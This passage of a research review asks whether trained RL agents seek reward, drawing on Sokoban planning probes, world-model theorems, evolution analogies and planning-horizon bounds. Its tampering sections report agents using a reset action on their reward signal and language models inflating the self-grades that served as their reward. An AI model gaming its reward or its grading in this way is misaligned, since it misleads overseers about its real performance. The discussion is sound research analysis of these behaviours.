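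A network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE while only the left of two arms gives a reward, learns to pull left. If the reward then moves to the right arm and training stops, the network keeps pulling left. Resuming training corrects this only slowly. For example, if the network pulls left 99% of the time, the baseline is 0 and the learning rate is 1, each left pull now returns 0 and produces no update. The network therefore learns nothing until it pulls right, which takes 100 pulls on average. If a single number controls the choice between the arms, the network takes about 165 pulls in total, on average, to favour the right arm.

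Suppose we use the same method to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network sees its past pulls and rewards, and we train it through many swaps before freezing its weights. After the next swap, it pulls the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other arm without further training.

In a slightly noisy version of the game, an ideal statistician would switch arms after about five blanks in a row. Suppose the good arm pays on 75% of pulls and the bad arm on 25%, the left arm has been the good one, and there is initially a 1% chance that the arms have swapped. Each blank on the left is three times as likely if they have swapped, so it triples the odds of a swap. The odds start at 1 to 99, reach 81 to 99 after four blanks, and reach 243 to 99 after the fifth, which makes a swap more likely than not. (This ignores the chance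 of another swap during those pulls.) A network that approximates this calculation has learned a small model of how the game changes. If it also had an input showing which arm was good, training could teach it to switch before it got any blanks.

The frozen network's behaviour alone doesn't establish Gwern's conclusion that it optimises reward. A practised learner can switch quickly without simulating anything, as the emptied-arm example showed, and Gwern points out that a simple rule could replace the network: keep pulling the same arm while recent rewards add up to enough, and otherwise switch. The reward is also evidence here about which arm is good, as it seems to be for mice in the two-step task. If an experimenter fed the network false reports of reward after each left pull, it would presumably stay on the left. This would show that its choices follow the signal, but not that it would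 take a new opportunity to falsify the signal.

The example shows that a network can track reward and act to get more of it even when the rule that updates its weights uses reward only as a multiplier. Turner's thesis therefore doesn't imply that trained networks won't seek reward. Researchers have to test a network or examine its internals to learn whether it does.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

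*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of a network that plays Sokoban. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network, of a type called DRC, learned by model-free training on 250 million moves and has no built-in world model. Its internal cells form a grid that matches the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

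Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by that evaluation when it acts. They first trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's steps onto the square. The probes used only the 32 numbers stored for the square in one layer, but they did far better than similar probes given the board itself. The network was therefore storing information about moves it hadn't yet made.

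Several decoded routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels the network first formed a short route through an obstacle, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with each extra round of computation, as they would if the network were searching iteratively.

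To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, the team built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity along the directions the probes had found, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, random change | Box takes the long route | Same, random change |
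|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the mechanism in another network of this type. The network stores future moves in 59 channels. Of these, 30 each represent a single direction and 29 combine two or more. Some of the connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model. The same connections also carry a negative signal back from an obstacle along a blocked path, erasing the path's last steps so a different one can take over. When the team stopped the 59 channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The network had trained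 only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the team strengthened the connections that extend paths.

This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce a planner, but weaker evidence about what such planners aim at. The search starts from boxes and targets, which fits Turner's picture of a goal built from things that accompany reward. But solving a Sokoban level always coincides with earning reward, so these experiments couldn't distinguish the goal of solving levels from the goal of earning reward. The network's layout also suits a game played on a grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network too, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

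### What competence implies about a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, whatever its design or training, must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, and there are at least two actions. The agent receives a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent must succeed with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. Its policy then fixes an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

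√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on an unknown share of pushes. With its first action, the agent commits to meeting its goal in one of two ways, either by getting the door to open at most k times in the next hundred pushes or by getting it to open more than k times. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. An observer can estimate the probability that the door opens from these choices alone, by finding the k at which the agent switches.

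If the door opens half the time and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the error in its estimate of that probability is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. Long goals require an accurate model even from an agent that often fails. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on the 501-step goals must still have the probability right to within 0.1.

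Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the 51-step bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event. An agent can therefore be very competent at ordinary goals without having learned what an unusual action would do to its reward channel.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a world model. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover agents that fail completely at some goals, but in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method still recovered accurate models from such agents on average. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), makes the same claim for environments that the agent only partly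 observes.

The theorem concerns the information an agent contains, and Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show the agent uses its model to plan. The model could be spread through a large set of stored responses. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so it doesn't show whether training will produce an agent that aims at reward.

### Reading a world model from stored values

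In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extract a world model from the stored values of model-free agents. The planning formula at the start of this report calculates Q from the transition probabilities P. Their method, P-learning, holds Q fixed and adjusts P until the two sides of the formula match.

An action's stored value for one goal often isn't enough to work out the probabilities of its outcomes. Suppose an action can lead to states A, B or C, with unknown probabilities a, b and c. For the first goal, reaching these states is worth 10, 4 and 4, and the action's stored value is 7. Then 10a + 4b + 4c = 7, and since the probabilities add up to 1, a must be 0.5. B and C are worth the same, so we know only that b + c = 0.5. For a second goal, the states are worth 0, 8 and 2, and the action's stored value is 2.5. Then 8b + 2c = 2.5, and since b + c = 0.5,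 b and c must both be 0.25.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite world without chance, training an agent on a single goal is almost always enough to extract a world model from it. If an action can lead to any state at random, their general guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. In practice, they got better results than the theory guarantees with only a few goals, training a simulated two-jointed arm to bring its fingertip to four positions. The agent's stored values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted world model had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching a set joint speed, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

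In another test, researchers trained one agent to drive a simulated car to certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. The agents had learned nearly the same model, including its errors, so knowing an agent's world model may not help much in identifying its goal.

The method has limits that matter for the dispute with Turner. It works only on agents that store action values, which policy-gradient agents may not do, and it doesn't cover environments with hidden states. An outside algorithm extracted the model, and the arm didn't use the model by itself to reach new speeds.

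### When agents can tamper

The most direct way to test for reward-seeking is to give an agent control over its own reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) did this with PPO agents in small grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides the task reward, it received a signal modelled on bodily needs. Its needs to explore, grasp and open each grew over time and fell when it did that action. The drive D was the sum of the squares of these three needs, and the signal at each step was the amount by which D fell.

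Such a signal has a ceiling. The payments over an episode add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each need starts at 0.5, so D₀ is 0.75 and no behaviour can earn more total reward than that. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Adding it cut the number of training runs that learned to solve the task from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80, and from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20 in a second task.

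These agents had no planner, and most had never learned the task, so it would be wrong to say they gave it up to tamper. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal at some point but ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned to reach it. The final policies were close to random. In the four versions of the main task, the agents used the tamper action on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a uniformly random policy.

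The trained agents were also poor at getting reward. Solving the task quickly earns a task reward of almost 1, and an agent can tamper once or twice on the way. A plan that did both earned at least 1.46 after discounting in every layout Metoyer checked, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. A signal planner with a correct world model would therefore have solved the task. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that random behaviour with a tamper action already collects nearly all of the bounded signal, which drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the tamper action restored success in 20 of 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

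The result supports part of Turner's argument, since the agents tampered without having reward as a goal in any useful sense. But it also makes the argument less reassuring, since tampering still ruined the training. This happened because the agents could tamper from the first step, a situation Turner advises designers to avoid. The evidence comes from one learning algorithm and two small tasks, and Metoyer didn't test whether different PPO settings would prevent the failure.

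Language models are a more relevant test of Turner's concession, since they already have a concept of grading from pretraining. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE to train two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment classification, arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In the first condition, the reward was the true score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

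When the Llama model's grades for its own summaries were used as its reward, it soon gave itself about 0.95, while its true score, based on overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. When the true score was the reward, it reached about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the average grade exceeded the true score by 0.55 even when the grade was not used as the reward. When it was, the gap was 0.92. The effect depended on the task and the model. Mistral, the other model, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

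REINFORCE would produce this grade inflation even in a model with no concept of reward. Whenever the model happens to write a high grade, the return G is high, and the update makes high grades more likely. The experiment therefore shows that models learn to inflate grades when doing so increases their reward, but it leaves open whether they do it in order to get reward.

A version of the devaluation test could help distinguish habit from reward-seeking. After training a model to give itself high grades, researchers would freeze its weights and tell it that low grades now earn the reward. A model acting from habit would keep writing high grades, while one that switched at once would be using its knowledge of what is rewarded. The researchers would need to check that the model wasn't just treating the announcement as an instruction.

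## The analogy with evolved human motivation

Humans are planners shaped by both natural selection and learning from reward, so people often cite them when arguing about what trained agents will want. Many of these arguments merge two analogies that support different conclusions.

The evolution analogy compares training to natural selection. Creatures that leave more surviving offspring pass on more of their genes, and over many generations this produces creatures with drives for food, sex and status. The lifetime analogy instead compares training to learning within one creature's life. Those drives reward the brain, which learns aims that no gene specifies and makes plans to achieve them.

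| | Evolution analogy | Lifetime analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | natural selection | the brain's learning rules |
| What counts as reward | surviving offspring | signals from inborn drives, such as the taste of food when hungry |
| What training changes | genes | connections in the brain |
| Agent | a creature with inherited drives | the part of the brain that learns and plans |
| Typical aims | food, sex, status | getting out of debt |

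The analogy with evolution is confusing because drives are both a product of evolution and the brain's reward function. Gene survival is a "reward" only in a loose sense, since a creature never receives a signal based on how many copies of its genes survive.

The forum post *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* turns the lifetime analogy into a theory that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning nobody has yet invented. In this theory, the reward function is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain. On this view, all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from inborn drives.

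### Creatures that test actions in the head

The philosopher Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, compared reinforcement with natural selection. He argued that psychology must explain intelligence without assuming it, and that Darwin's theory already shows what such an explanation looks like. On his view, psychology cannot, for instance, put clever little people at the controls of the nervous system, because that assumes the intelligence it is meant to explain.

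Dennett later described a ladder of imaginary creatures. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries out actions in the world and repeats the ones that bring reward, which corresponds to the model-free learner. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, corresponds to the planner. It first tests actions in an inner model, so it can reject a bad one without being hurt. Below them on the ladder are Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour improves only through natural selection, and above them are Gregorian creatures, which also think with words and other tools from their culture.

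Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls his four types of creature "cartoons" and describes animals that fall between the Skinnerian and Popperian types. These animals immediately feel good or bad about an option, and that feeling ranks the option before they try it. In the Garcia effect, for example, a rat learns from a single bad experience to avoid a food. The rat behaves as if it had updated a model of the world, but an experimenter can easily trick it because it relies on an association with smell. Dennett thinks people do something similar when they reject a hypothesis because they dislike the sound of it, before working out what it implies.

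A Popperian creature also needs a way to score the outcomes it imagines. In the lifetime analogy, inborn drives provide the first scores, and learning extends scoring to things the drives can't detect.

### How someone comes to want to be out of debt

Nobody is born with a concept of debt, so people must acquire any aims that involve it. Steven Byrnes, who described the planner with edited desires, has an account of how this happens. His example is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, but the same steps apply to debt.

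First, the brain builds a world model by learning to predict what it will experience. A woman who has taken out loans learns how interest grows and what happens when she misses a payment. This knowledge doesn't yet make her want anything.

The next step is credit assignment, which determines which thoughts a reward or punishment affects. A debt collector shouts at her on the phone, and inborn circuits make her heart race. The learned part of her brain had not predicted such a strong reaction, so a correction lowers the value of owing money, which she was thinking about at the time. Months later she pays off a small loan and feels more relief than she expected, so another correction raises the value of being out of debt. Credit assignment can also change the value of the wrong thought, which is one way people acquire superstitions.

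The new value can guide plans. Suppose being out of debt is worth 10 to her, and her brain scores each thought by the chance that it leads there, minus the effort involved.

| Thought | Chance of success | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wish I had no debts" | 2% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Spend a bit less each month | 20% | 0 | 2 |
| Keep a strict budget and work evenings for three years | 70% | 3 | 4 |

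Moving from the wish to the small savings raises the score by 1.8, and moving on to the three-year plan raises it by 2. In Byrnes's account, each rise produces a positive prediction error that strengthens the new thought, while moving back to a lower-scoring thought produces a negative error that makes her drop that thought. So she keeps the three-year plan, even though its payoff comes long after the few seconds within which the brain usually connects a cue with a reward. Daydreaming about being rich scores lower because it is unlikely to make her rich.

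Byrnes concedes that he has no rigorous model of the planning step. The forum post *social agency* disputes that his cake example involves planning from a learned world model, and suggests that he instead learned from other people to connect thoughts of food with ordering it. The objection has some force, since many people order cakes and most people with debts have heard advice about budgets. A solution that nobody had shown the person, such as a new way round an unexpected obstacle, would be better evidence of planning.

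### Where reward functions come from

Researchers can use computer simulations to test thousands of reward functions and see which drives selection would favour. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward function as the one that leads a learning agent to the highest average fitness over a range of environments. The researchers choose what counts as fitness. The agent learns only from the reward function, not from the fitness score.

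In one of Singh and colleagues' worlds, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. An agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions on model-free learners that lived for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was only 0.04 a step. With much larger penalties, the agents drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

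In another world, food was kept in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still made opening boxes rewarding, so the agents practised on empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with a reward based only on fitness had to start learning to open boxes when the food appeared.

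Those agents didn't plan, but a later experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) used one that did. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which is visible only once the bird reaches it. After the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird learns a world model and plans with it at every step, but the model doesn't record which corridors the bird has just checked.

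| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random moves | 60.5 |
| Small reward for eating, large reward for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird did far worse than chance. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best reward function made it keep exploring, though its model was no better. In longer runs of the same task, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) found that a bird with this reward ate about 65% as many worms as one that kept track of where the worm could be.

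Sorg and colleagues then let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. With a reward only for eating, every action scored 0 when the worm was beyond that horizon, and the bird moved at random. They added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. This reward is 0 for an action the bird has just taken there and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago, so the bird searches systematically until the worm comes within range. At some horizons, the added reward helped as much as planning two steps further. At a horizon of 8 or more, the bird could plan a path to any worm, and no other reward function could do better than rewarding only eating.

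A different reward can also protect a planner from errors in its model. In another version, the bird couldn't tell apart two positions inside a dark room. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.014 worms per step. When the reward function penalised places where its predictions had been wrong, it went round the outside and ate 0.090 worms per step.

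Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose C(s, a) is any set of scores the designer wants the planner to give its actions, and T is its world model, however wrong. The designer can get exactly those scores by setting the reward to

R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max C(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each one. Planning adds the subtracted amount back, which leaves C. Such a reward function may look nothing like the designer's goal, even though it makes the agent achieve that goal.

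### Why evolved drives differ from fitness

In these experiments, the researchers' score corresponds to reproductive success, and the reward function corresponds to inborn drives. An animal can't simulate how its actions will affect the number of its great-grandchildren. It does better with drives for more immediate things that have usually led to offspring, just as the bird did better with a reward for exploring. Drives can also make up for what an animal doesn't know, as when disgust at rotting meat protects an animal that has no concept of bacteria.

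Singh and colleagues point out that sex is more directly related to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but that both only predict it. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who similarly concluded that if an agent fully understood how the world works, a desire for as many descendants as possible would contribute more to evolutionary success than desires for food and sex. Without that understanding, desires for intermediate things have evolutionary value.

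The simulations leave out much of real evolution. The researchers chose the possible reward functions and searched them directly using a fitness score they had defined. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) is closer to natural evolution. Its agents inherit reward functions from their parents and learn from them during life. Their age and energy determine when they reproduce and die, so no central program selects which agents reproduce. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey tests a method that keeps updating the reward function as a simulated ecosystem changes.

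Sorg and colleagues also devised a planner that uses the designer's score to improve its own reward function during its lifetime. Animals have no direct equivalent, because they never observe their reproductive success as a score. If a species' circumstances change, its inborn drives can stay poorly suited to them for many generations.

### Contraception and heroin

Both analogies bear on the common inference that selecting agents for X produces agents that want X. Contraception is the usual counterexample from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but their descendants often use contraception to have sex without reproducing.

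A longer planning horizon can separate a drive from the result that selection favoured. Suppose a creature values sex at 5 and the effort of raising an infant at −8. If it plans only one night ahead, it has sex and an infant follows. If it plans years ahead, it scores the same act at −3 and abstains, unless it has contraception, which brings the score back to 5.

Now suppose the creature also loves children, and raising one is worth 10 to it. Having a child scores 5 + 10 − 8 = 7, which beats contraception at 5, so it goes back to reproducing. But using contraception and adopting an infant also scores 7, and passes on none of its genes. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* makes a similar point about its author's wish for children, which comes from liking them and a vague sense of moral obligation. He suspects this wish is another proxy for reproduction, perhaps more robust than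 the desire for sex but not fundamentally different.

The heroin case belongs to the lifetime analogy. Heroin would strongly activate the brain's reward circuits, yet most people who know this don't want to take it. They imagine taking it and judge the outcome by values they have already learned, much as the learned-value planner scored the reward button before ever holding it. If they did take heroin, the reward could change those values and they might come to want it.

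Refusing heroin is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because someone who cared only about future reward would also refuse if they expected the misery of addiction to outweigh the high. If the first dose adds 100 units of reward and each of the next hundred days subtracts 5, the total is −400. A cleaner test would be a drug or brain implant that gave intense reward for life with no harm to health. Someone who refused it because they would stop caring for their children would be putting the children ahead of the reward.

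One clear counterexample shows that selection for X doesn't guarantee an agent that wants X, but it doesn't show how often selection fails to produce one. Turner's evolutionary argument against expecting trained agents to want reward also counts against assuming that training for helpful behaviour will produce an agent that wants to help.

### Objections to arguing from evolution

Evolution could hardly have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness. They had no concept of it, and genes can't write a learned idea into a brain or easily attach a desire to one. Machine training directly adjusts the connections that hold learned content, and a language model may already have a concept of reward from its training text. The evolution analogy therefore gives little reason to think that such a model can't come to want reward. But it remains uncertain which aim training will produce, because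 different aims can earn the same reward.

Evolution's feedback is also slow and sparse. An agent in the food-and-water world receives 75,000 rewards in its life, while selection acts on one fitness total. The simulations suggest that this lack of feedback can't fully explain the gap between drives and fitness. Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on their list over many lives. The list included rewards based on fitness alone, but others did better because the agents couldn't learn well enough from fitness-based rewards in the time available.

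The same research limits how far the analogy extends to more capable agents. In the simulations, the bird gained nothing from a substitute reward once it could plan far enough ahead. Selection among very capable planners might therefore favour those that want the very result they are selected for. Humans may have begun planning decades ahead too recently for selection to have had this effect, though the simulations didn't test that.

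Another problem is that some people pursue pleasure for its own sake. Turner accepts this, and thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. People are therefore poor evidence that agents trained by reward never come to want reward. They aren't straightforward evidence for the opposite view either, because pleasure may differ from the signal that trains the brain, as the work on "wanting" and "liking" suggests.

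Turner's colleague Quintin Pope made a broader criticism in 2023. He argued that evolution mostly shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuits, so machine training has much more in common with learning within one life than with evolution. He also rejected the popular example that evolution trained people to seek sugar and fat in the wild and they now eat ice cream instead. In his view, modern people like ice cream because they grew up with it and eating it rewarded them, not because they learned their tastes on the savannah and carried them into a new environment. He concluded that agents tend to do what they are rewarded for, so developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour.

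Natural selection is probably a poor model of how training changes a neural network, but it arguably still resembles a designer who writes a reward function, a comparison that Sorg and colleagues draw. Ice cream is rewarding because humans evolved to find sugar and fat rewarding before ice cream existed. Similarly, a designer can choose a reward that works in familiar conditions but fails when an agent learns from it in new ones. Advice to avoid rewarding bad behaviour helps only if the designer can recognise that behaviour when the agent discovers it.

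Pope's criticism also doesn't apply to the heroin case, because that case is about learning within one lifetime. The criticism does weaken Turner's use of evolution as a counterexample, but Turner's main argument is about how reward changes a network, so it doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

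## When simulating further ahead improves choices

The simulated bird in the last section found more worms as it planned further ahead, until its plans could reach any worm in its small, predictable world. In harder worlds, each extra step of simulation shows more of where an action leads but adds another chance of error.

### Less data, new goals and extra search

A world model can learn from every step an agent takes, including steps that bring no reward, so a planner should need less experience than a model-free learner. In Sokoban, Thinker solved far more levels than its counterpart without a world model after the same amount of training, which fits this expectation. But in 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that earlier planners with learned models had trailed well-tuned model-free agents on Atari games, even in data efficiency. A common approach at the time was to predict every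 pixel of the screen, though most pixels are irrelevant to choosing the next move. MuZero did better with a model that predicted only what its search needed.

Planners have a clearer advantage when the goal changes. Agrawal and colleagues trained world models on recordings to predict what follows each action, and specified a goal only when the planner ran. The same model can be used for many goals, whereas a model-free learner usually needs new rewards and more practice for each one. The recordings still have to cover the situations the agent meets while pursuing a new goal.

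Extra search can also improve an agent without retraining its policy. For example, Alrasheed and colleagues improved a robot's performance by using a world model to choose among its policy's proposals.

### Planning while learning and planning while acting

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much of MuZero's strength comes from planning when it chooses a move. MuZero uses search to pick its moves, both during and after training, and to produce the examples its network learns from. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scored each version on a scale from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (the full MuZero).

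| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead during training) | 46.7% |
| Only to produce examples for the network | 68.5% |
| Only to pick moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Search after training made a large difference in only two tasks, Go and swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright.

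Too much search could lower scores. In the tasks other than Go, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with 10 to 50 simulations per move. When they raised this to 625 after training, the median score fell 4.7 points below its usual level. Replacing the learned world model with the true simulator gave a median gain of only about 2 points, so errors in the world model weren't the main limit.

The learned values were often a bigger problem. In one Sokoban test, the agent simulated each of the five possible moves once and took the one that led to the highest stored value. Even with the true simulator, it did much worse than when it followed its policy without any search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function was unreliable for positions that follow unlikely moves, because the agent had rarely visited them.

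They also warn that popular tests may not require much planning. MuZero's policy had already learned from MuZero's search, so further search could improve it less. The robot policy of Alrasheed and colleagues had no such training, which may be why choosing among its proposals helped more.

### When planning pays for people

In the two-step task described earlier, people's choices showed a mixture of planning and model-free learning. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players of that task who gave planned values a weight anywhere from 0 to 1, with many different learning rates and degrees of randomness. Across the whole range, players who planned more won almost nothing extra. Kool and colleagues traced this to five features of the task.

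| Feature of the standard task | Why planning earns little | Change that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Every chance of winning stays between 25% and 75% | Two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average | Widen the range |
| The chances drift slowly | Stored values can keep up | Make them drift faster |
| 30% of first choices lead to the less likely situation | A good plan often ends in the wrong place | Make each choice always lead to the same place |
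| Each situation offers two options | Both situations often contain a good one, so the first choice matters less | Offer one option in each |
| The player either wins or gets nothing | One result reveals little about the chance of winning | Pay points equal to the option's current value |

In the simulations, each of the five changes made little difference on its own. Together, they made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong, a figure that is so large partly because the original link was close to zero.

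Kool and colleagues then built a game with all five changes. Each trial started with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and each planet gave between −4 and 5 points. A planner who has just done well on the red planet will choose the red-planet ship from either pair, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

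About 400 people played either this game or the standard task online, for 125 trials each. In the new game, people who planned more earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. In the standard task the correlation was 0.10, which could easily be chance. Fitted earnings in the new game rose from 0.58 points per trial with no planning to 1.25 with only planning, while in the standard task they stayed at about 0.52.

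People also planned more when planning earned them more reward. The median weight on planned values was 0.48 in the new game and 0.27 in the standard task. Kool and colleagues caution that players may not have weighed the effort of planning against its benefits, because the reliable routes or the possibility of losing points could have prompted planning directly.

Planning helps in the emptied-arm maze for much the same reasons as in the new game. The loss of food is large, sudden and obvious, and turning right always leads to the other food. If the food had decreased slowly from 10 to 3, the stored values would have fallen with it, and planning would have helped little.

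### How errors build up

A planner gains from looking ahead only if its predictions remain good enough to rank its options. Suppose a world model predicts the position of a rolling ball, and each prediction is off by at most e, even when it starts from the correct position. From the second step on, the model starts from its own slightly wrong prediction. Its sensitivity, L, is the most that one step of prediction can multiply a difference in the starting position. Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds up to e, so after H steps the error is at most

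e + Le + L²e + … + Lᴴ⁻¹e = e(Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is 1, the sum is eH. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound behaves very differently when L is below 1 than when it is above 1.

| Sensitivity L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (a ball settling in a bowl) | 6.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 (a ball on a flat table) | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 (a ball rolling off a ridge) | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

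Better one-step predictions keep the error bound small for surprisingly few extra steps when L is above 1. With L at 1.1, the bound passes 1 metre at step 26. Halving the one-step error delays this to step 32, and cutting it to a tenth delays it only to step 49.

This is a worst case, since real errors partly cancel and few systems are equally sensitive everywhere. An error that shifts every option's score by the same amount doesn't change the choice. Replanning also limits the effect of errors.

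A planner can also adjust how far ahead it simulates to suit the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error its model accumulates around each state and simulates fewer steps where that error is large. The agent learned a policy more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

Another remedy is to remove small errors before they grow. Soltani and Agostinelli (2026), in *Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a world model that represents states as discrete values. If a value can only be 0 or 1 and the model predicts 0.93, rounding restores it to 1. They report that such a model can run for thousands of steps without accumulating error, while continuous representations degrade. Their planner solved over 89% of Rubik's Cube problems and over 96%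 of Sokoban problems despite changes such as blurring and different lighting. Rounding suits puzzles with clearly distinct states, but it can't correct a prediction that is closer to the wrong value.

### Choosing how far to look

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent with an imperfect model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it will be judged on. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound that explains why. They measure the horizon by the discount factor, since a planner with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The agent plans with γ, but its success depends on a larger factor, γₑ. Its planning loss is the return it gives up, compared with the best possible policy, in the state where this gap is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more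 than

(γₑ − γ)R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here R is the highest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that, with this γ and the known rewards, would be the best one for at least one possible set of transition probabilities.

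The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so mistakes about what follows can't affect the choice. As γ rises, more policies could rank best, and the agent has more chances to overfit by picking one that looks good only because of gaps in its data.

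The terms below are for a world with ten states, two actions, R = 1, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, with all 1,024 policies as candidates.

| γ | Steps ahead | Cost of ignoring distant rewards | Model error, n = 10,000 | Total | Model error, n = 100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 0.1 | 98.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 66.7 | 58 | 124.7 | 18.3 | 85 |
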